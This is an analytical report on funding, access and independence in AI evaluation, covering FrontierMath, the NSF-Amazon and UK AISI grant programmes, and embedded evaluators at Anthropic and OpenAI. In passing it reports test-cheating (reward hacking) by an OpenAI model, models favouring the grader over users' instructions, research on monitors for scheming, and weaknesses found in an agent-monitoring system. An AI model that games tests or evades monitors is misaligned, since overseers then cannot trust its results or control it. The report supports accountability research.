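| Problems | What OpenAI had | Number | Solved by GPT-5.4 Pro |
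|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | Problem and solution | 237 | 52% |
| Tiers 1–3 | Problem only | 53 | 42% |
| Tier 4 | Problem and solution | 28 | 25% |
| Tier 4 | Neither | 20 | 55% |

If OpenAI had benefited from its access, we would expect the model to do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. It did better on those problems in Tiers 1–3 but worse in Tier 4, and Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, five of them from the withheld group (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*).

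These results are evidence against large effects but provide little evidence about small ones. The smaller group had only 53 problems, so the gap in Tiers 1–3 needed to be about 15 percentage points to be statistically significant. The held-out problems may also have been easier or harder than the rest.

### Was o3's score inflated?

Epoch had not run the December test of o3. Glazer personally believed the score was legitimate, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had done its own evaluation. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that Epoch published its own results on April 18, 2025. The model scored around 10%, less than half the score OpenAI had announced.

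OpenAI had not necessarily misreported anything. Its December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch's, according to BusinessGhana, though the higher one got the attention. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch gives three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have given o3 more computing power per problem, or used better supporting software. OpenAI had also tested the model on 180 problems, while Epoch used 290.

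The change of problems can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers, while 10% on 290 means about 29. Even if all 29 were among the original 180, o3 would have solved only 16% of them in Epoch's test. Much of the difference must have come from something else, such as computing power or changes to the model after December, when it was not yet publicly available.

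Both scores are also too low to suggest that o3 had memorized the solutions, since a model that had memorized them should have solved most of the problems. A smaller advantage is harder to rule out, because Epoch's 10% is an average across the whole benchmark and does not show whether o3 did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had.

Mistakes in the benchmark might provide a better test of whether o3 had memorized answers. While testing its models, OpenAI found more errors in FrontierMath than expected, and Epoch began an independent audit. Epoch used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to flag suspicious problems, which mathematicians then checked. In June 2026, Epoch released a revised version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12 (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). A model that had memorized Epoch's wrong answers would tend to repeat them,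 while one that solved the problems would not. If OpenAI released o3's answers from December 2024, outsiders could look for this pattern.

The errors also show a benefit of giving a company access, since OpenAI's testing helped expose a serious weakness in the benchmark. But a company has more reason to report errors that lower its score than errors that raise it, so an audit of every problem in the benchmark is much more trustworthy than a list of corrections from the company.

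Whether o3 deserved its 25% matters less now, because newer models from more than one company have far surpassed it. In Epoch's tests, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 87% of Tiers 1–3 and 88% of the revised Tier 4, compared with about 75% of Tier 4 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*). Anthropic did not have the access to problems and solutions that OpenAI had. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then reached 97.6% on Tier 4, equivalent to missing one of 41 problems. In September 2026 Astra solved the one remaining Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it had become too easy to show differences between the best models.

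Disclosure therefore remains a concern, because a future benchmark could have the same kind of contract, and its users might again not know that the company with the top score had paid for the questions.

### What Epoch changed

Epoch promised to publish information about industry funding and access to data, and to tell all future contributors before they agreed to take part. Its disclosures since then have mostly been specific. Epoch states on its results pages that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. In its report on GPT-5.4, Epoch gave the exact number of problems and solutions OpenAI held. Our World in Data, which republishes the scores, repeats the funding notice.

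Epoch also said it would keep ownership of future benchmarks and offer AI companies equal access. It continued to take their money. When Elon Musk's company xAI paid Epoch and gave it computing credits to test Grok 4, Epoch signed no non-disclosure agreement and kept the right to publish any result. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4, and Epoch published the score and explained that technical errors had affected eight of the 48 problems. One unflattering result can't prove that Epoch is independent, but readers could see who had paid and judge the score.

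The largest change is in a newer benchmark, which Epoch introduced in *FrontierMath: Open Problems*. Schmidt Sciences, a charity, gave a grant for it. The benchmark consists of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, so there is no answer key for a company to obtain. Epoch wrote programs to check proposed solutions and sells access to them on the same terms to anyone. Buyers who find a solution must tell Epoch and the mathematician who contributed the problem, which makes it harder to keep a success quiet until a product launch.

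Epoch owns this benchmark outright, but OpenAI still helps pay for it. As of July 2026, OpenAI was the only organization that had bought access to the checking programs, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, and Epoch uses the proceeds to cover its costs. Other companies can buy the same access, but until one does, OpenAI is again the only AI company that can check its models' answers whenever it likes. Epoch has made the arrangement public this time.

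## Government research funds that take AI company money

Epoch AI negotiated with OpenAI alone, and later said it should have pushed harder. Government agencies should be able to get better terms from AI companies, because they contribute their own money and can publish the rules before anyone applies. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research in most fields of science, and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) have shared the cost of AI research with companies that sell AI. NSF barred its partner from helping choose grants, but UK AISI's published rules were less restrictive.

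### NSF and Amazon

In 2019 NSF and Amazon announced joint grants for research on fairness in AI, which covers problems such as speech recognition that works badly for some accents. Each planned to contribute about $10 million over three years, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021). Researchers applied to NSF, which chose the winners through its usual peer review.

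Under NSF's (2019) call for proposals, Amazon could not take part in the review, observe it or read the proposals. It received only summary information, such as how many proposals had arrived and how reviewers had rated them overall. Once NSF had picked the winners, it gave Amazon their names and budgets so that the company could pay its part. By the last round, NSF (2021) also barred Amazon's employees and consultants from joining a proposal unless their main job was elsewhere and they took part in that role.

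The separation between Amazon and the research was weaker after the award. Amazon paid each team through its own contract or gift, and it could require progress reports, calls, meetings and on-site reviews. NSF told researchers not to share anything confidential with the company. Amazon's staff could advise teams that agreed to it, but the teams could ignore the advice.

NSF and Amazon both received a free licence to any inventions. Teams also had to release their code under licences that let companies build it into closed commercial products, unless NSF and Amazon both agreed to a licence that forbids this. The most important protection was that researchers had to publish all results promptly, though they could hold back data and software describing an invention until they had filed for a patent.

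### Benkler's objection

Yochai Benkler, a law professor at Harvard, criticised the programme in the journal Nature while the first call was still open. He wanted society to demand more public money for independent research "rather than hoping that industry funding will fill the gap", as quoted in AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* (2019). He also wanted governments to make companies share data with publicly funded researchers through protected databases.

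NSF replied that Amazon would play no role in selection and that the research would be open to everyone. This is a good answer to the worry that Amazon would turn away its critics, but it doesn't address the choice of subject. The call for proposals carried both organizations' names and included a promise that funded projects would "enable broadened acceptance of AI systems". A proposal to show that some use of AI should stop would have fit that aim poorly. Still, the suggested topics included detecting bias in systems already running and proving that some definitions of fairness contradict each other, so projects could produce results that a company might not like.

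The programme also did little to give researchers access to company data. NSF's *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI* argued that researchers would draw better conclusions if they knew more about how companies build and use AI. But the 2019 terms allowed Amazon to offer only software, computing power and similar help. That is much less than Benkler had asked for, because computing power doesn't show researchers how Amazon's own systems treat its customers.

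### What the fairness grants produced

NSF made 21 awards in the first two rounds, according to Amazon Science's *U.S. National Science Foundation, in collaboration with Amazon*. It made 13 more in the last round, worth up to $9.5 million (NSF 2022). Many had little to do with Amazon's business. The 2022 winners included projects on hospital patients at risk of seizures, refugee resettlement and the risk scores that juvenile courts use.

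Other projects were closer to Amazon's own business. A team at the University of Illinois received $500,000 to develop tests of whether speech recognition works for people with regional accents or severe disabilities. Amazon could use these tests to improve its voice assistant, Alexa, but outsiders could also use them to show that Alexa works poorly for some users. A team at Columbia University studied discrimination in auctions, pricing and marketing. The project's summary gave examples from job and housing adverts, loans, ride-hailing and social media, but none from online shopping.

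None of the 13 project titles from 2022 names Amazon or its products. This is only weak evidence that researchers avoided the company, since academics often study a general problem and test whichever systems are easiest to access.

One of the awards also supported research inside the technology industry. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) looked at how companies involve users in finding problems with algorithms. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (2023) looked at how employees in different roles work together on fairness. Both papers acknowledge Amazon's funding, as NSF's terms required, and also name Cisco as a funder. The FrontierMath contract, by contrast, had restricted disclosure of OpenAI's funding.

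It is harder to find out how much Amazon paid for each project. According to NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*, the agency's public award figures leave out the company's share. Amazon's own list probably leaves it out too, because several awards on the list are for about $393,000, even though teams in the last round had to request at least $600,000.

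### The Alignment Project

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for alignment research. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, were among the first backers, alongside public bodies from Britain and Canada and charities such as Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, when the total passed £27 million.

OpenAI gave about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the fund. The British government's press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, gives this figure but no amounts for Microsoft, Anthropic or Amazon Web Services, so it does not show the companies' combined share.

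UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The average grant was about £450,000. At that rate, the original £15 million would have paid for only 33 projects. This is a strong argument for accepting the extra money, although some of it came from public and charitable backers.

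### Who chose the projects?

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, written for the August 2025 applicants, and the institute's later answers to their questions describe the selection process:

1. UK AISI checked that applicants were eligible, and its research staff reviewed short outlines of their projects.
2. Applicants on the shortlist spent several weeks improving their proposals with one of those staff, whom the institute calls a research sponsor.
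3. A panel assessed the full proposals. Research sponsors could not sit on it, because they might favour the projects they had helped with.
4. Each backer "may review and score applications according to their own criteria".
5. A selection board made the final decisions.

The separation between sponsors and the panel is a sensible precaution, similar to the Health Effects Institute's use of separate committees. The backers' right to score applications is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its money did not influence the existing process and only increased the number of "already-vetted, high-quality projects" the fund could support.

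The simplest explanation is timing. UK AISI planned to tell applicants the outcome in November 2025, and OpenAI announced its grant three months later. If the panel had finished ranking the proposals by then, OpenAI's money could have funded proposals further down the list without changing any scores, and OpenAI would have had a right that it never used.

But OpenAI's statement would also be true if the company had chosen which of the vetted projects to pay for. Its contribution would cover about 12 average grants. Suppose the other backers' money paid for the panel's 48 top-ranked proposals. OpenAI would have had no say over topics if its money went to the next 12. If it could instead pick any 12 of the remaining 53 on the shortlist, it could shape a fifth of the programme, even though expert reviewers had assessed every project it chose.

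The timing argument doesn't apply to Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, which were backers before applications opened. The rules allowed either company to score proposals, but that doesn't show that either did. The February announcement mentions expert reviewers and a "moderation board" but no scoring by backers. It is unclear whether any company scored applications, how much weight the selection board gave to such scores, and whether a backer could decline to pay for a project that the board wanted. A list showing who paid for each project, and whether that backer had scored it, would answer most of these questions.

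Whether the Alignment Project counts as pooled payment also depends on these details. The guidance seems to describe a looser arrangement, in which several funders share one application process and may each apply their own standards.

### Publication and ownership

Some applicants asked UK AISI whether the funders would have to approve their publications. The institute replied in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that it would settle any restrictions case by case, depending on the project and its funder. Ordinary grant rules would apply to most projects, but those with venture capital might face limits on commercial or sensitive information. The institute advised applicants to check the funder's requirements before releasing results.

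NSF had negotiated clearer terms:

| Term | NSF and Amazon | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Company access to applications | Totals only | Each backer may review and score them |
| Publication | Researchers must promptly publish all results | Limits decided case by case |
| Free licence to inventions | Goes to NSF and Amazon | Goes to the Alignment Project |
| Funding agreement | Separate ones with NSF and Amazon | With one or more of the backers |

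A paper on how an AI system gets around its safeguards might help people who want to misuse it, so a short delay in publishing can be justified to give companies time to fix the problem. But a funder could also call a finding "sensitive" because it is embarrassing. A better rule would list the acceptable reasons for a delay, set a maximum length and let someone other than the funder decide.

The licence matters less for independence because it lets the project use an invention without stopping others from using it. The project can also pass this right on, so it could presumably let its company backers use the invention for free. That would benefit safety if the invention worked, but would also give the companies another reason to prefer research they can use.

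UK AISI told applicants it would consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards. Neither the guidance nor the clarification document sets out a recusal rule or contains the text of the funding agreement.

### Two advisers with ties to the fund

According to UK AISI, the Alignment Project has seven expert advisers who "guide the direction and research focus" of the fund. At least two of them have ties to organizations that gave or received money.

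Zico Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, about a year before the project began. The fund's website and the government's press release list his university post but not his OpenAI board seat, although the press release announced OpenAI's contribution.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, advises the fund and founded LawZero, a nonprofit that received one of the 60 grants. UK AISI names him as LawZero's founder in its announcement of the grant but doesn't mention there that he advises the fund. The government's press release lists him as an adviser but doesn't mention LawZero, so a reader would need both pages to notice the connection.

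Under the published selection process, advisers have no part in choosing grants, so Bengio may have had nothing to do with the decision on LawZero. If he did, recusal would be an easy remedy, because he could still help with the other 100 applications on the shortlist. A ban on grants to advisers' organizations would be safer but would do more harm, because the field has few experts and many of them run groups that need funding.

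Recusal works less well for Kolter's tie to OpenAI. The company did not apply for a grant, so there is no single decision for him to avoid. It might care about the direction of the whole programme, which the advisers are there to guide. Disclosing the tie next to his name would be easy, and a board with varied backgrounds would limit any one adviser's influence. The other members include the head of the nonprofit Redwood Research, several academics, and a researcher at Google DeepMind, which is not a backer.

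### Methods or scrutiny?

The Alignment Project seeks "mitigations to safety and security risks from misaligned AI systems", according to UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*. The institute suggests that applicants also look for ideas in lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Anthropic helps fund the project, so the institute is referring applicants to a funder's research agenda. This is probably a minor influence, because the lists are optional and most alignment researchers would already know them.

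The projects that UK AISI highlighted mostly develop theories and methods. Economists at Yale and MIT will study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Physicists at Stanford will test a way of training models that makes the outcome easier to predict. Also at Stanford, Benjamin Van Roy will build a mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerous system, and another team will study what data an AI system needs to reflect people's real preferences (Stanford MS&E).

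None of these projects is designed to test whether ChatGPT or Claude harms its users, or whether a backer keeps its safety promises. The four projects and LawZero's are a small, hand-picked sample of the 60, but the call for proposals has a similar focus. It is for ways to reduce the risks from misaligned AI rather than for audits of particular companies. Applicants could propose policy research or investigate new threats, but only if this fitted the fund's priorities.

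Research that companies can use may still be bad for their business. LawZero wants to build an AI that makes and checks hypotheses but has as little drive to act as possible, while the fund's company backers sell agents that act for their users. If LawZero's approach proved much safer, it would strengthen the case against those products. Van Roy's model could do the same if it showed that common training methods lead to disaster. So a fund can favor research on methods over scrutiny without favoring conclusions that suit its company backers.

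It's also hard to attribute the choice of topics to company money. UK AISI has its own alignment researchers, some of whom used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and they might have chosen the same priorities for a fund with only public money. The institute also tests the companies' models itself, so it may have seen less need to pay academics to do it. But £27 million is a lot of money in a small field, so some researchers who could have studied the harms of existing products will have a good reason to work on alignment instead.

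### The AI Safety Fund

The AI companies' joint AI Safety Fund supports a similar mix of work. It gave more than $5 million to 11 new grantees, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, received money to build monitors for scheming, in which AI agents covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. The California Institute of Technology will use AI to detect biological threats made from proteins. The fund also asked for proposals on evaluating AI agents, so its work is a little closer to its backers' products than the Alignment Project's is. Its weakness is that no public agency leads it, so nobody with a separate source of money can refuse the companies if they ask for a say over grants.

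### The missing second round

In February 2026 the British government said a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer. UK AISI now says on the project's website that applications are closed and that it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to offer other academic grants (UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*). It gives no reason for the change.

NSF's programme with Amazon also stopped after three rounds, while the Health Effects Institute has had joint funding since 1980. A long-lived fund gives researchers another source of money if they annoy a company. UK AISI recommended that Alignment Project grants last between six months and two years, so most of the 60 teams will need new funding by early 2028. If no similar fund exists by then, some of them may have to ask OpenAI or Anthropic for money directly.

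## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some AI evaluators take no money from the companies they examine, but they still need permission to see unreleased models and internal records. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outsiders much more access. Both said they would host embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with nearly the same access as employees.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the first pledge in September in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called on every frontier AI company to give outside evaluators ongoing access so that they could report incidents, examine how the company trained its models and check whether it kept its safety commitments. He named METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI models can do on their own, as an example of a suitable evaluator. He compared the arrangement to banking,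 where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's staff. Gyges (2026) quotes this part of the essay in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answers the title's question with an unqualified no.

On September 12 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Anthropic and other companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

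### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had started work at Anthropic a month before Amodei's essay. From August 12 to October 29, its staff put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time workers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that the METR team now had employee-like access. Six METR employees received company equipment and a workspace.

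METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. It stressed that both figures were uncertain. The true pace could easily be 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

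Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, as Boero (2026) wrote in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require cuts. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) said this power covers certain sensitive findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes a broader power. It says Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November report, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

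Anthropic told METR that the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is plausible, and the motive could partly be safety if faster competition makes AI more dangerous. But the same reason could justify removing almost anything interesting about the pace of Anthropic's research. Readers can learn that METR thinks the pace has doubled, but they can't see most of its reasons. They have to rely heavily on METR's judgment, because its estimates from benchmark scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the method. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

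### The contract with Accenture

METR takes no payment from Anthropic for this work, but Accenture does. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The announcement does not specify how much of Anthropic's investment will go to Accenture.

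Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but the employees assigned to Anthropic may worry more about keeping the contract. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in customers considering AI safe. The Dodd-Frank Act addressed a similar concern by limiting what else credit rating agencies could sell.

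Stanciuc reported that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, but one company can't easily set up a pool, which needs other contributors and someone to run it. Anthropic could still have let someone else choose the evaluator while paying for the work itself. The Gujarat experiment gives some reason to think this would help, although it did not test that change on its own.

### OpenAI's four assessors

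In September, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to test and seven principles for them to follow. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Security researchers often agree to similar delays, but a delay also lets a company announce the problem and the fix together, which makes the news more favorable to the company.

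In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations:

- **Apollo Research** will place six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to undermine the company's controls, and whether anyone would notice.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and "reward hacking".
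- **METR** is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. A second assessment will test the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its models.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the inner workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training.

Goodfire's role is the hardest to call independent evaluation, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. This suggests Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI could make another offer.

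The programme gives the assessors much less access than Altman had promised. Transluce, the evaluator, writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers made the same complaint. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had picked credible partners, but noted that it presented the programme as meeting the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

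Transluce has published its terms with OpenAI in unusual detail. It accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and temporary workspace. OpenAI approves each team member, can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest, and decides whether to grant further requests for access. Transluce will publish a list of its requests and OpenAI's refusals, which should make it embarrassing for OpenAI to refuse a reasonable request.

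All three of these evaluators can publish their conclusions, but within different limits:

| Evaluator | What the company can cut or ask to cut | What the evaluator can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Any non-public information | That Anthropic made cuts, and whether findings depended on them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How the cuts affect its conclusions |
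| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Transluce also cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This may be the most serious restriction, because a company's most capable models are often unreleased, and outsiders have no other way to test them. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public may not learn if an internal model is found to be dangerous.

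### Whether employees can speak freely

An embedded evaluator can learn things in conversation that aren't in any document. Apollo Research can publish what it learns this way only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule could prevent errors, since an employee may misremember or know only part of what happened. It also lets OpenAI decide whether to confirm an employee's account of a problem when there is no other proof.

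Employees may be reluctant to say much. On October 9 OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust", saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he said that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

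Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to protect confidential information, and an employee could break its rules while trying to help an evaluator. But whatever happened, other employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell METR. Clear written rules on what staff may share with embedded evaluators would help both sides.

### Where METR's money comes from

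METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens, the units in which companies measure and sell the use of their models. METR uses these tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so the companies subsidize some of its other work too. At Anthropic, METR used the tokens mostly to analyse data.

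Gyges argues that tokens worth millions of dollars are hard to distinguish from cash. The tokens do save METR money, but they are less useful than cash because METR can't pay salaries with them. In August 2026 METR also announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which should allow it to pay for a good deal of computing if a company stopped providing it for free.

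The critics also worry about who these other donors are. Gyges says the main donors to Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, are investors in Anthropic. The charity's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. The charity once funded the research centre from which METR split off in 2023. Gyges writes that METR seems to have mostly cut that tie, but that it recently received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR but admits having no proof.

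Bak-Coleman describes the same pattern across the field, with wealthy people investing in AI companies and also funding the charities that help set up evaluators. A rule against taking company money does not cover such funding. It also would not stop an evaluator from accepting a donation from an AI company's employee or from someone who had grown rich from the company's shares.

A donor's shares could matter more than the size of the donation. Suppose someone owns $1 billion of Anthropic shares and gives an evaluator $10 million. A report that cut the value of the shares by 2% would cost the donor $20 million, twice the grant. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some of these donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. This would remove the personal profit, but a charity holding Anthropic shares still has more to give away when the company does well.

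Neither critic shows that a donor has influenced a METR report. Many of these donors give because they fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, so they might welcome an alarming report about Anthropic. They could have more influence over which subjects are studied. Donors who worry mainly about losing control of AI will tend to support evaluators who share that worry, leaving fewer people to study, say, whether chatbots harm teenagers. Most of the assessments at OpenAI fit this pattern, since they are about whether models might deceive or evade their developers. But OpenAI chose to focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so the donors are not the only explanation.

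### METR's record of criticism

METR had criticized Anthropic before the company let METR's staff in. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used AI models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. In March, METR (2026) had reviewed another Anthropic report more favorably. That report covered the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, and METR found most of its evidence clearly presented.

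METR kept its access after the sharper criticism. Its staff began their eleven weeks at Anthropic three months after the May review. OpenAI also kept working with METR after receiving unwelcome findings. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents, and on October 22 METR reported that they had found several new weaknesses. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI named METR an embedded assessor.

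In November METR published two reports on Anthropic. The second, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), examined what the company had said in August. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR could also compare the public version of the August report with a private one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put the most likely figure just below two and said it was plausible that the speed-up had exceeded that. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been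 more informative than "less than two".

The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two and Anthropic thought its private estimate was more likely too high than too low. But it hid how close the figure was to two and how unsure Anthropic had been. Only someone with the private version could have noticed this, which is perhaps the best argument so far for letting evaluators work inside the companies.

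This is good evidence that METR will contradict Anthropic in public, but Anthropic had little to lose from this finding. Amodei had argued in September that AI was increasingly building its successors and that the industry should slow down, so a faster pace supported his case. Some investors might also see the faster pace as good news. We would learn more about METR's independence if it found that Anthropic had broken a safety commitment, or if it found just before a launch that a model was too dangerous to release.

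METR has sometimes had less freedom to publish. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the resulting post. METR (2026) reported an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and said the review had not changed any conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information.

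OpenAI still approved some embarrassing details. METR reported that it caught the model cheating on tests more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR usually measures how long skilled people take to do the tasks that a model can complete half the time. The cheating made this measure almost useless, because the result was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and above 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

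METR cannot rule out that the terms of its agreements affect what it examines. In the full version of its May review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR did not assess whether Anthropic had been right to leave non-public evidence out of the February report. In an earlier exercise with several companies, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR could disclose a company's non-public information only with that company's approval. An evaluator that works under rules like these for years may stop proposing questions if it expects to be unable to publish the answers.

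### What the critics say

Gyges calls METR a "fig leaf" and gives three reasons in addition to its funding. METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and it shares an office building with some of them. And Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it.

The point about size is partly right. Two and a half full-time people can investigate one question well, as METR did in the autumn, but they can't monitor everything Anthropic does. The social ties are harder to judge. Gyges writes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside. METR could keep employees with such ties off the work, but that won't help much if most qualified people in a small field know one another.

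The objection about power is the most convincing. A bank supervisor works for the government, and a bank can't remove the supervisor after a bad report. Anthropic can end METR's access whenever its agreement allows, so Amodei's comparison with banking made the arrangement sound much stronger than it is. Gyges wanted Anthropic to give an auditor legally enforceable powers instead.

METR had not claimed to have such powers. In its June post on GPT-5.6 Sol, it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". Transluce writes that embedded assessments cannot replace other kinds of public transparency and oversight. METR and Transluce thus answer the charge that evaluators exaggerate their role, but a company might still use the evaluators' presence to argue that it needs no regulator.

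Evaluators have also set standards for themselves. METR and Transluce belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organizations that published an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". In its conflict-of-interest policy, METR asks staff to imagine publishing every detail of a possible conflict. The conflict is a problem if a reasonable outsider would then trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman doubts that the field passes this test. He asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell and that a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" had funded the inspectors.

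METR's record is a stronger reply to the critics than its policy. Gyges wrote two months before METR's November reports, which METR would hardly have published if it were unwilling to criticize Anthropic. Other evaluators have also reported unwelcome results despite close ties to the companies. Apollo Research, for example, has received a grant from the companies' joint AI Safety Fund. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that joint work with OpenAI showed that, as training goes on, models can increasingly favour what the system grading them appears to reward over users' instructions. OpenAI helped produce that result, though, so it is weaker evidence that Apollo would publish something OpenAI wanted to keep quiet.

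### How much evaluators need the companies

METR's published evaluations show how much it depends on developers' cooperation. Its website lists 15 reports on AI models since March 2023. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with the developer, including every report on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three, which it produced without a company's involvement, all covered Chinese models (DeepSeek and Qwen) whose weights anyone can download.

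If a company cut METR off, METR could still test Claude or ChatGPT after release, since anyone can pay to use them. But it would lose access to private reports, unreleased models and conversations with staff. Donors can pay to replace any free tokens METR loses, but they can't buy it this access.

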